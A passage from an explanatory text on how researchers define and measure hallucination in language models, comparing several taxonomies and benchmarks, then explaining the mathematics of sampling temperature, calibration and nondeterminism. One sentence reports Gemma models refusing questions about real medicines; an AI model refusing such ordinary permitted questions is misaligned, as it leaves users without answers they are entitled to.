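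One taxonomy divides factuality hallucinations into contradictions and fabrications. A reply that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone is a contradiction, because the historical record names Alexander Graham Bell. A reply that says building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" extinct is a fabrication, because no record of such an animal exists. The difference is small, since most people would call the tiger story false too. It matters more to a fact-checker, who can refute the telephone claim with one reference but has to search for records of the tiger and find none.

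In this scheme, intrinsic hallucination remains as one kind of faithfulness hallucination. In the survey's example, a text places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the region's mountain ranges. Huang and colleagues also include faulty reasoning, such as a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Their last kind is failure to follow instructions, which makes the definition of hallucination too broad. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The model has done the wrong task, but its only claim is true and well supported. Liu and colleagues treat failures to follow instructions as a separate kind of error, which seems right.

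*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. The output can conflict with the user's input, as when a summary of a text about a friend called Hill renames him Lucas. It can conflict with what the model wrote earlier, as when a reply about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, first names Adam Silver and later names his predecessor, Stern. Or it can conflict with established facts, as when a model says the mother of Afonso II was Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona.

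Zhang and colleagues use "context" to mean the model's own earlier output, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean text that the user supplies. A "context-conflicting" hallucination in the first survey is therefore not the same as a "context inconsistency" in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also use "conflict" to cover more than contradiction. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. Ji and colleagues would call this extrinsic, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a conflict with the input. To have a clear standard, they also count every unverifiable claim as a conflict with fact, although they concede that an idea for a research paper may be unverifiable and still sensible. This rule is easy to apply, but the name is misleading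 because a claim that nobody can check doesn't conflict with any known fact.

Both surveys solve the original problem. Only wrong answers to a question asked without a source document now count as hallucinations, as the person asking would expect. The difficulty is finding the facts to check an answer against. Zhang and colleagues point out that no single authoritative source exists, and that choosing the right source for a given question and answer can be hard.

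A second difficulty is that classifying an answer as a hallucination does not tell a developer whether the fault lies in the model or in its training data. Huang and colleagues describe a model whose training data repeatedly state that Edison invented the light bulb, although he improved on earlier designs. When asked who invented it, the model credits Edison. They count this as a hallucination because it is factually wrong, but the model has reproduced its training data accurately, so the fault is in the data.

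### Checking the answer against the training data

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to both surveys for this reason. They argue that factuality and hallucination are separate problems, and that hallucination concerns only what the model had access to in training or in the prompt. Three of them, Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung, had also worked on the original survey. *HalluLens* keeps that survey's two terms but openly redefines them.

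An extrinsic hallucination is now "a generation which is not consistent with the training data" and which the input neither supports nor refutes. The original survey used "extrinsic" for a claim that a reader could not verify from the source. The answer "Paris, in 2024" to the Olympics question is extrinsic in that older sense, but it is not a hallucination in the new sense if the training data cover the Paris Games.

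In the definition of extrinsic hallucination, "not consistent with" the training data is best read as "not supported anywhere in" the data. In logic, two statements are consistent if both could be true, and by that standard most inventions would be consistent with the training data. In one example from *HalluLens*, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and replies that it is known for its unique collections of novels. Probably no document in the training data denies this, but Bang and colleagues count it as extrinsic because the store is absent from the data. They also say that content is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it.

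In the notation used earlier, with $D$ now standing for the whole input and $T$ for the collection of training documents, the new sense adds a third condition to the original two:

$$D \nvDash s,\quad D \nvDash \neg s \quad \text{and no } t \in T \text{ has } t \vDash s$$

The last condition applies to one document at a time because the training data contain many contradictions, and a contradictory collection, taken together, would entail every claim. But read literally, the condition is too strict about claims that combine facts from several documents. Suppose one page gives the year a bridge opened and another gives the dates of a mayor's term. Neither page alone supports the claim that the mayor was in office when the bridge opened, though someone who read both could work it out. A sensible judge would allow such steps, but the definition doesn't specify how many.

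Bang and colleagues also broadened "intrinsic" to cover content that the input does not support, as well as content that contradicts it. In the original survey's Ebola example, the added claim about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine was the standard illustration of an extrinsic hallucination. Under the new definitions, the claim is intrinsic because the article does not support it, and it is not extrinsic for any model whose training data report the trials. If the claim had been invented, it would arguably meet both definitions, since the article would neither support nor refute it and the training data would not support it.

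### Outdated answers

*HalluLens* uses a question about the most recent Summer Olympics to illustrate an answer that is wrong but not hallucinated. Someone asks the question in December 2024. The model's training data end in September 2023, and it answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in July and August 2021. The answer is false because Paris had hosted the Games a few months before the question, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data.

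Huang and colleagues do count outdated answers as hallucinations, and group them with inventions about recent events. In their example, a user asks who will be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. The model replies that Michelle Obama has announced her candidacy and leads in the polls, and it supplies endorsements and a policy platform. As with the Olympics question, the model needed to know about events after its training to answer correctly. But the Obama answer was never true, unlike the Tokyo answer. Checking against the training data separates the two answers, while checking only against the present state of the world marks both as false.

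Bang and colleagues want to separate outdated answers from invented ones because the remedies differ. Newer documents can correct an outdated answer, and a model invents less if it declines to answer when it is uncertain. A developer could not tell from a single combined error rate which problem to work on.

The Tokyo verdict depends on whether the model is given the current date, because "latest" refers to the moment of the question. Text from 2023 would often have mentioned that Paris was due to host the Games in the summer of 2024, and many chatbots receive the current date along with the user's question. A model with both facts could work out that Tokyo was probably no longer the latest host. Answering "Tokyo" would then conflict with the training data and the input taken together, even though each sentence about Tokyo in the data was accurate. The verdict holds for the example in *HalluLens*,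 which gives the model no date, but it may not hold for a product that supplies one.

The same reasoning also exempts popular myths. The first version of the paper describes the exempt answers as wrong "because e.g. the world has changed in the meantime". In the July 2025 conference version, Bang and colleagues drop this explanation and exempt any factually inaccurate answer that is consistent with the training data. They therefore reclassify TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, as a test of factuality. On this view, the claim that Edison invented the light bulb is not a hallucination if it appears in the training data, even once.

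Ravichander (2025) instead uses the training data to sort errors after finding them. Its benchmark, HALoGEN, covers about 150,000 outputs from 14 models. Type A errors are likely to come from incorrect recall of the training data, Type B errors from incorrect statements in the data, and Type C errors are fabrications. The Edison answer would be a Type B hallucination. This classification gives developers the information that Bang and colleagues want them to have, while still counting false answers that mislead users as hallucinations.

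### Wikipedia as a stand-in

Bang and colleagues see an advantage in using a reference, the training data, that is "defined internally with respect to the model". Deciding what is true can be controversial, whereas the training data are a fixed body of text. The definition is clear in principle, but almost nobody can apply it directly to a commercial model, because developers seldom publish the training data and outsiders therefore cannot search it for a claim.

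They solve this by assuming that most advanced models have been trained on Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* makes the same assumption and describes Wikipedia as a proxy for what a model should know.

The assumption is reasonable for well-known pages, but Wikipedia is only a small part of a model's training data. This matters for LongWiki, a test in *HalluLens* that requires answers of at least a paragraph, for example about how Cyclone Bejisa affected the island of Réunion. One model splits each answer into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues leave out the wider internet because a search could find facts from after the tested model's training. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the passages supported 71% of the claims. Some of the remaining 29% may have come from other websites in its training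 data, and those would not be hallucinations by the paper's definition.

Once Wikipedia is the reference, it also becomes hard to tell a hallucination test from a factuality test. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia and ranks models in a similar order to their own test. Both tests also count refusals separately from wrong answers. But Bang and colleagues take all their questions from Wikipedia, to keep the answers within what the models have probably read.

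### What the HalluLens tests found

The main test, PreciseWikiQA, consists of 5,000 short questions, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". Bang and colleagues started with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and divided them into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in the network of links between pages, assuming that central topics appear more often in training data. They drew 500 pages from each level and picked a random section from each page. A language model wrote a question about the section and, in a separate step, answered it from the text. The researchers discarded questions that were unanswerable from the section or had answers longer than ten words.

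The program writes new questions for each evaluation, so a developer cannot train a model on the test in advance. Results still varied little over three runs, with an average standard deviation under about one percentage point. A second model judged whether each reply was a refusal and then whether it was correct. In sample checks, 97.2% of the reference answers were right, and the judge was about 96% accurate on both decisions. Some questions are still open to dispute. For example, the answer to who "relieved" General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951 could be President Truman, who dismissed him, or General Ridgway, who took over his command.

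Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024, all since overtaken by newer ones. The table gives results for five of the 13. The column for wrong answers as a share of all questions is calculated from the published refusal and error rates.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, share of attempted | Wrong, share of all | Correct, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
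| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 17.3% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but almost as many wrong ones. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the test whose size is public, had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, 27%, but it declined to answer 57% of the questions. Which of the two did better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The smallest Llama model gave the fewest wrong answers overall because it attempted so few questions, and it got nearly half of those wrong.

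Declining often does not make a model's remaining answers reliable. Claude 3 Sonnet declined as often as Llama-3.1-405B, but its error rate on the questions it attempted was more than twice as high. Reliability also depends on which questions a model declines and whether it knows the answers to the others. Bang and colleagues call every refusal in this test "false" because they assume the training data contain the answer. A model that cannot recall the answer would presumably do better to say so, but their definition depends on what was in the data, not on what the model retained.

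### Questions about things that do not exist

The third test in *HalluLens* avoids much of the problem with hidden training data by using newly invented things. Nobody has to inspect the data to know that they contain no facts about such things. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names of supposed animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from real names, and checked them against large databases of species and drugs. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, including Storyhouse and the printer brand JetPrintIMIO, and confirmed that a search engine returned no results for the names.

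They then asked the models about each name, using one of ten phrasings, and counted how often the reply treated the thing as real.

| Model | Mixed names of species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 36.9% |
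| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 86.4% |

All of these models did worse on the species and medicines. One plausible reason is that a mixed Latin name contains real parts, and many real species are just as obscure. A person who had never heard of "Penapis lusitanica" might also assume that it existed. An expert might notice that the two halves don't belong together, but should still look it up.

The test measures whether a model accepts a fake name as real, rather than how much it invents. A Claude model described one nonexistent plant as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that this was all the factual information it could confidently provide. The reply fairly counts as a failure, but it contains far less invention than a page on the plant's habitat and medical uses would. Google's Gemma models refused every question about invented medicines, but they also refuse questions about real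 ones, so the refusals do not show that they recognised the names as fake.

### Stating the reference each time

In a paper first circulated in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu and colleagues propose a general definition with three parts that every test designer has to specify, rather than choosing between the world and the training data. The reference world is whatever determines whether a claim is true, which could be a document, a database, a game or the real world. The view is the part of that world available to the model when it answers. The conflict policy determines what takes precedence when sources disagree.

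In their Sherlock Holmes example, the prompt places Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. If the designer gives the prompt precedence over outside knowledge, the reply is false and therefore a hallucination. If facts about the real world take precedence, the reply is true, and "221B Baker Street" becomes the false answer, at least as a statement about a real person. The model sees the same prompt in both cases, so the view is the same and only the policy differs.

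In their notation, $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $C(y)$ the set of checkable claims in it. A function $T_{W,P}$ marks each claim true, false or unknown, given the reference world $W$ and the conflict policy $P$. Then:

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{some } c \in C(y) \text{ has } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

This formula includes neither the training data nor the view. A model that answers a question without a source document has nothing to consult, but a false answer still counts as an error. The view is useful mainly for explaining an error and finding a remedy. For instance, a web search improves the view without changing what is true.

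With suitable choices, the formula gives the same classifications as the other schemes. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the real world of December 2024, which matches Huang and colleagues' classification, but not if the reference is a copy of Wikipedia from September 2023, which matches how *HalluLens* classifies it. Liu and colleagues recommend a dated copy of this kind for open questions, because nobody can write down the whole world. The test then measures agreement with a stated source rather than absolute truth.

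Two people who disagree about the Tokyo answer will fill in the formula differently, so a critic could call it a form rather than a definition, but each can at least see why the other disagrees. A more serious problem is that the formula conflicts with Liu and colleagues' description of it. They say that hallucination comes from an inaccurate picture of the world inside the model, and they exclude cases where the model is uncertain but training has encouraged it to sound confident. The formula applies only to the output, so a confident false claim counts as a hallucination whatever produced it. For labelling answers, the formula is more usable than the description, because a reader can check a claim but cannot see the model's internal picture.

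The scheme works best in small artificial worlds. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simple grid-based games, chess positions and records of computer sessions, where a program can work out the correct answer to every question. Some of the games contain notice boards with false information, and the stated policy is that the model should trust its own observations over the boards. Across 839 questions about the grid games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hallucinated 5.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.4% of the time about things directly in view but 25.3% of the time about causes and effects, such as what a fire or flood would do next. These labels are about as certain as labels can be, but the model always has a description of the game to work from, so they offer little guidance on how to judge an answer to a question about the real world when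 there is no source document.

### The same answers under each scheme

The newer meanings of "extrinsic" have not replaced the old one. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, define extrinsic hallucinations as output that the training data do not support, but attribute this definition to the original survey, which does not contain it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites the same survey for a third meaning, claims that are false about the real world. The three meanings often agree, and if a model names the wrong television station for the debut of an obscure Canadian series, the answer is normally extrinsic under all of them. They differ when an answer is correct, outdated or a common myth. A published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

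The table below applies the schemes to five answers, all from December 2024. The first two come from models with no document. For the third, the model has a document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, and the user asks where the document says they took place. The fourth is the description of the nonexistent bookstore. The fifth summarises an article about the Paris Games and correctly adds that Los Angeles will host the 2028 Games, which the article does not mention.

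| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", from a model whose data cover the Paris Games | Extrinsic | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "Tokyo", from a model whose data end in September 2023 | Extrinsic | Factuality | Conflict with fact | Not a hallucination | Hallucination if the reference is the world in December 2024, but not if it is a copy of Wikipedia from September 2023 |
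| "Paris", despite the Cape Town document | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Conflict with input | Intrinsic | Hallucination if the document takes precedence |
| Storyhouse is known for its collections of novels | Extrinsic | Factuality | Conflict with fact | Extrinsic | Hallucination, because the store does not exist |
| Los Angeles will host in 2028, added to a summary | Extrinsic | Faithfulness | Conflict with input | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination: unknown from the article, true of the world |

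A few of these labels require interpretation. Huang and colleagues do not discuss true additions to a summary, but they treat an unsupported addition as a hallucination in a similar case, where a model assumes that a scientist called Dr. Kim comes from South Korea. For the Cape Town document, the user wrote "according to the doc", so any policy other than giving the document precedence is hard to defend.

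The schemes agree most on the Cape Town and Storyhouse answers and least on the Los Angeles addition, although nobody disputes that the addition is true. When a question comes with no source document, the Tokyo answer is the best test of a definition, because its classification depends on whether the model has to match the world as it is now or only as its training data describe it.

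## What temperature changes in a model's output

Temperature affects how the program picks each token, while the definitions of hallucination apply to the finished answer. The usual advice is to set temperature low for factual questions and high for creative writing. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching guide, calls this advice useful but incomplete. The mathematics of temperature shows fairly precisely which errors a low setting can prevent.

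### The formula

At each step a model first computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The program divides each logit by the temperature and then turns the results into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of picking token $i$, $z_i$ is that token's logit, and $T$ is the temperature. The exponential function $\exp$ makes every score positive. The sum runs over every token $j$ in the vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $T=1$, dividing by $T$ changes nothing, so the program draws from the model's own distribution.

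The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a nearly identical formula describes how likely a system is to be in each of its energy states. A cold system stays close to its lowest-energy state, and heating it spreads the probability over more states.

Tokens keep the same order of probability at every positive temperature. If token $a$ has a higher logit than token $b$, dividing both by the same positive number leaves $a$ ahead. The exponential function keeps larger numbers larger, and both tokens have the same denominator, so $a$ also has the higher probability. A false token with a higher logit than a true one therefore remains more probable, whatever positive temperature is used.

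The second fact concerns odds. When we divide one token's probability by another's, the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{p_a(T)}{p_b(T)} = \exp\left(\frac{z_a - z_b}{T}\right) = \left(\frac{p_a(1)}{p_b(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens are their odds at $T=1$ raised to the power $1/T$. Odds of 2 to 1 at $T=1$ become 4 to 1 at $T=0.5$, 32 to 1 at $T=0.2$, and about 1.4 to 1 at $T=2$.

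*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) describes the two extremes of temperature, $T$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, provided no other token ties with it. As $T$ grows without limit, all tokens approach the same probability. For Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with its vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that would be less than 0.001% each, and the output would be gibberish.

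At $T=0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software instead uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

The University of New Mexico guide says that "Temperature doesn't change what the model knows". This is right, since the model computes its logits before temperature is applied. But temperature affects which token is added to the text, and therefore the logits at every later step. For example, if "Haruki" is sampled, "Murakami" is likely to follow.

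### Three possible answers

In an invented example, a question has three possible answers, each a single token, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at $T=1$. Changing the temperature to $T$ raises each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and divides the results by their sum. At $T=0.5$ the power is 2, so the three numbers become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

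| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Error rate if the first is true | Error rate if the second is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 58% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 34% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 8% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

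Lowering the temperature drives the error rate towards zero if the first answer is true and towards one if it is false. If the second answer is the true one, a user who asked repeatedly at $T=1$ would get it about three times in ten, but would never see it with greedy decoding.

When the most likely answer is false but the true one is a close second, a moderate cut in temperature can reduce the error rate. Further cuts raise it again. Suppose that at $T=1$ the false name "Haruki" has a probability of 0.40, the true name "Jon" has 0.35, and 25 other names have 0.01 each. At $T=0.5$, "Jon" rises to 0.43 because the 25 unlikely names lose nearly all their probability to the top two. It then falls to 0.34 at $T=0.2$, 0.21 at $T=0.1$, and zero at $T=0$.

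Real answers usually take several tokens, and picking the most probable token at every step does not always produce the most probable text. But a single-token example is enough to show what temperature does at each step.

### Calibration and the best guess

Lowering the temperature helps on a given question only if the model's most probable answer is true, which the user normally doesn't know. Over many questions, the effect depends on calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model is calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

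Take 1,000 questions on which a calibrated model has the odds in the example. The first answer is true for about 500 of them, the second for 300 and the third for 200. Sampling at $T=1$ picks the first answer half the time, so it gets 250 of the first group right. It gets 90 of the second group and 40 of the third, for a total of 380, or 38%. The general calculation is:

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

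Greedy decoding gets all 500 questions in the first group right and all the others wrong, so it scores 50%. It gains 250 correct answers and loses 130. Scores at intermediate temperatures fall in between, with 42% at $T=0.5$ and 48% at $T=0.2$.

No other way of choosing an answer is more accurate than greedy decoding in this example. A rule that picks the three answers with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ is right with probability $0.5q_1 + 0.3q_2 + 0.2q_3$. This is a weighted average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it cannot exceed 0.5, which greedy decoding reaches by always picking the first answer. This supports the usual advice to lower the temperature for factual questions. But greedy decoding still gets half the answers wrong, and those errors come from what the model has learned rather than from random sampling.

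The accuracy gain from low temperature depends on how the model spreads probability across the possible answers. For a calibrated model with one answer at 0.9 and two at 0.05, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises accuracy from about 82% to 90%. If ten answers are equally likely, both methods are right 10% of the time. Low temperature therefore doesn't help with an obscure question when the model has no information to separate the candidates.

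Calibration is also an assumption, and it can fail. If a model gives a popular myth a probability of 0.5 on every question of a certain kind, greedy decoding will repeat the myth every time. Sampling would occasionally produce the true answer, but a user who asked only once could not tell that it was true.

The comparison also covers only guesses and leaves out "I don't know", which temperature affects in the same way as any other completion. If "I don't know" is the third answer in the example, a model that declines 20% of the time at $T=1$ will decline about 1% of the time at $T=0.2$. If it is the first answer, the model will decline more often as the temperature falls.

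Low temperature can also make a model's answers seem more certain than they are. At $T=0.2$, a user who asks the example question 100 times will get the first answer about 92 times, even though that answer has only a 50% chance of being true if the model is calibrated. Developers can often see the original figure because OpenAI's developer interface and the open-source program vLLM typically report probabilities computed at $T=1$, whatever temperature was used to pick the tokens, as Moslonka and colleagues point out. These probabilities do not reveal every error, since a model can also give a false answer a high probability at $T=1$.

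### The errors that low temperature removes

Low temperature does remove errors that come from drawing an unlikely token. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, and at each step has a 1% chance of drawing a token that fits badly. The chance of at least one such token is:

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

On average there will be two unlikely tokens. Most such tokens need not create a false claim, because they may be rare synonyms or odd commas. An unlikely token does more damage when it is the first digit of a year or the start of a surname, because the model then continues from it as it would from any other text.

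Lowering the temperature sharply reduces the risk of drawing a badly fitting token. If a single such token has a 1% probability at each step at $T=1$, the odds against drawing it rise from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1 at $T=0.5$. The chance of drawing at least one such token in 200 steps falls from 87% to 2%, and is negligible at $T=0.2$.

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, use the same kind of calculation for lists such as the parts needed for a machine. If each of ten items is right with probability 0.9, the whole list is right only about 35% of the time. They warn that the formula wrongly treats errors as independent. A model that misreads a requirement early tends to get wrong every later item that depends on it. The 87% is likewise a rough guide to how small risks add up over a long text.

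The University of New Mexico guide gives a small example of an error of this kind. It prints six answers from Qwen3:14b, a fairly small open model, two at each of three temperatures, explaining the origin of "Kannon", the Japanese name of a Buddhist figure. The main account, from Sanskrit through Chinese to Japanese, was accurate in all six, but one of the answers at $T=1.4$ gave the Sanskrit name in strange characters instead of the standard script. Six answers can't establish a rate, but the pattern is what the formula would predict for a question whose main facts the model has learned well.

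Removing unlikely tokens also removes variety. When the compilers asked for an unconventional name for a cat, all three answers at $T=0.2$ were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", while the answers at $T=1.4$ included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". More varied output is not necessarily better, though. The guide cites a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperature was associated with slightly more novelty and moderately more incoherence.

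Two other common settings also remove unlikely tokens. Top-k limits the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Neither setting changes how the tokens rank by probability, so they can't move a true answer ahead of a false one.

### Repeatability and truth

A low temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, which people can mistake for reliability. In the three-answer example, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, whether or not it is true. Freeman and colleagues work for Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, where engineers want the same diagnosis each time they submit the same sensor readings. They accept that lower temperature reduces variation between runs, but they don't count it as a way to reduce hallucination because it cannot correct missing,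 outdated or wrong associations in the model.

Repeatable output lets a developer reproduce a false answer, study it, and check whether a change to the prompt has fixed it. This is harder if the answer appears only one time in ten. However, asking the question again no longer helps detect guessing. Five different answers suggest that the model is guessing, but five identical answers at $T=0$ are almost no evidence either way.

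### Why answers can vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt ought to produce the same text every time. The University of New Mexico guide calls the method purely deterministic, but most services that run it are not. In 2024 Google's *Experiment with parameter values* described responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a little variation still possible.

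The variation starts with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each addition, and the order of the additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing a logit takes a very large number of additions, so doing them in a different order can change the logit slightly.

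A user's logits can depend slightly on how busy the server is. A server groups the requests of many users to save time, and the number of requests in a group, called the batch size, affects how it splits up the sums and the order in which it adds them. Another common explanation for the variation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. He rejects this for language models, because the standard programs that compute logits add in a fixed order for a given batch size, and the same set of requests gives exactly the same result each time.

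These differences are tiny and usually don't affect the text. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a small change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the two versions can become increasingly different.

He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The 1,000-token responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two versions do not conflict, since Queens is part of New York City, so this split did not involve hallucination, but a near-tie between a true and a false date could split in the same way.

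He then replaced the relevant programs with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. Anyone willing to accept the slower speed can therefore get the same answer every time, but that answer may still be false.

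A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 20 times to list likely destinations for a traveller from Indianapolis, with a probability for each. The 20 lists contained 27 different destinations at temperature zero and 32 at $T=0.2$. A single list at $T=0.2$ contained about 19 destinations, so variation between lists accounts for only part of the 32. The researchers attribute the variation at temperature zero to floating-point effects on graphics chips.

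### Which models still let users set temperature

Choosing a temperature is becoming unnecessary for some of the best-known models. In 2024, developers using Google's Gemini 1.5 models could set any value from 0 to 2, with a default of 1.0. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the setting at 1.0, warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

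Google's warning about looping at low temperature conflicts with the University of New Mexico guide, which attributes a passage in which Qwen3:14b kept repeating the phrase "exasperatingly exiguous" to high temperature. Repetition can happen at either extreme. High temperature flattens the distribution, which gives recently used words more chance to return. Very low temperature sharpens it, so if the most probable continuation of a phrase is the same phrase again, there is no random draw to break the cycle. Google's warning is more relevant to anyone who lowers the temperature to avoid false answers, because that change can introduce looping.

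After first advising against changes to temperature, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, meaning that developers should stop using them. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released the same day, ignore all three settings, and Google announced that later generations would reject requests containing them. By December 2026, Google was telling developers to remove the settings for every Gemini 3 model, explaining that "The model manages its own sampling". It was also telling them to remove the settings when moving to Gemini 4.

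Anthropic appears to have made a similar change. A developer who had followed the company's migration guide reported in an April 2026 forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. This account is second-hand but specific.

People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still choose any temperature, since they control the program that picks the tokens. Some hosting services also let users set it. Huang, Diggans and colleagues, for example, tried ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 through a company that hosts Llama models.

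To make Gemini's output more consistent, Google now recommends writing explicit rules in the system instruction, the text a developer places before the conversation. Unlike a change in temperature, these rules can change which token ranks first, for better or worse, because added text changes the logits.

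## The argument that the most probable completion can be false

A low temperature makes a model more likely to give the answer it already ranks first, so it helps only when that answer is true. This suggests an argument that lowering the temperature cannot remove hallucination:

1. At a low temperature, a model nearly always produces the completion it ranks highest.
2. The ranking reflects patterns in the model's training text.
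3. Those patterns can place a false completion above every true one.
4. So a model at a low temperature can produce a falsehood, and will tend to repeat it whenever someone asks the same question.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 explains how a well-trained model could rank a falsehood first. The argument claims only that this can happen, so one clear case is enough to prove it. A user will care more about how often it happens.

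Three 2023 papers with a first author named Kang are relevant to the argument and easy to confuse. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, provide the main evidence for premises 2 and 3. They did not vary the temperature, so applying their results to it is an inference. Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, used greedy decoding throughout and recorded many false answers, but they do not draw the general conclusion. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, present a method for correcting sentences as a model writes them, and do not discuss temperature. None of these papers contains the whole argument, so citing "Kang et al. (2023)" for all of it would be inaccurate.

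### Tokens, texts and meanings

Premise 1 is true of single tokens, because the probability of sampling the top token approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. But users care about whole answers, and the most probable text does not always begin with the most probable token or express the most probable meaning.

Suppose a user asks who designed a certain bridge, and the model gives "John" a probability of 0.6 and "Mary" 0.4. Several candidates are called John, so the likeliest surname after "John", which is "Hill", gets only 0.5. After "Mary", the surname "Stone" gets 0.9. The two full names then have these probabilities:

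$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{John Hill}) &= 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30\\
P(\text{Mary Stone}) &= 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36
\end{aligned}
$$

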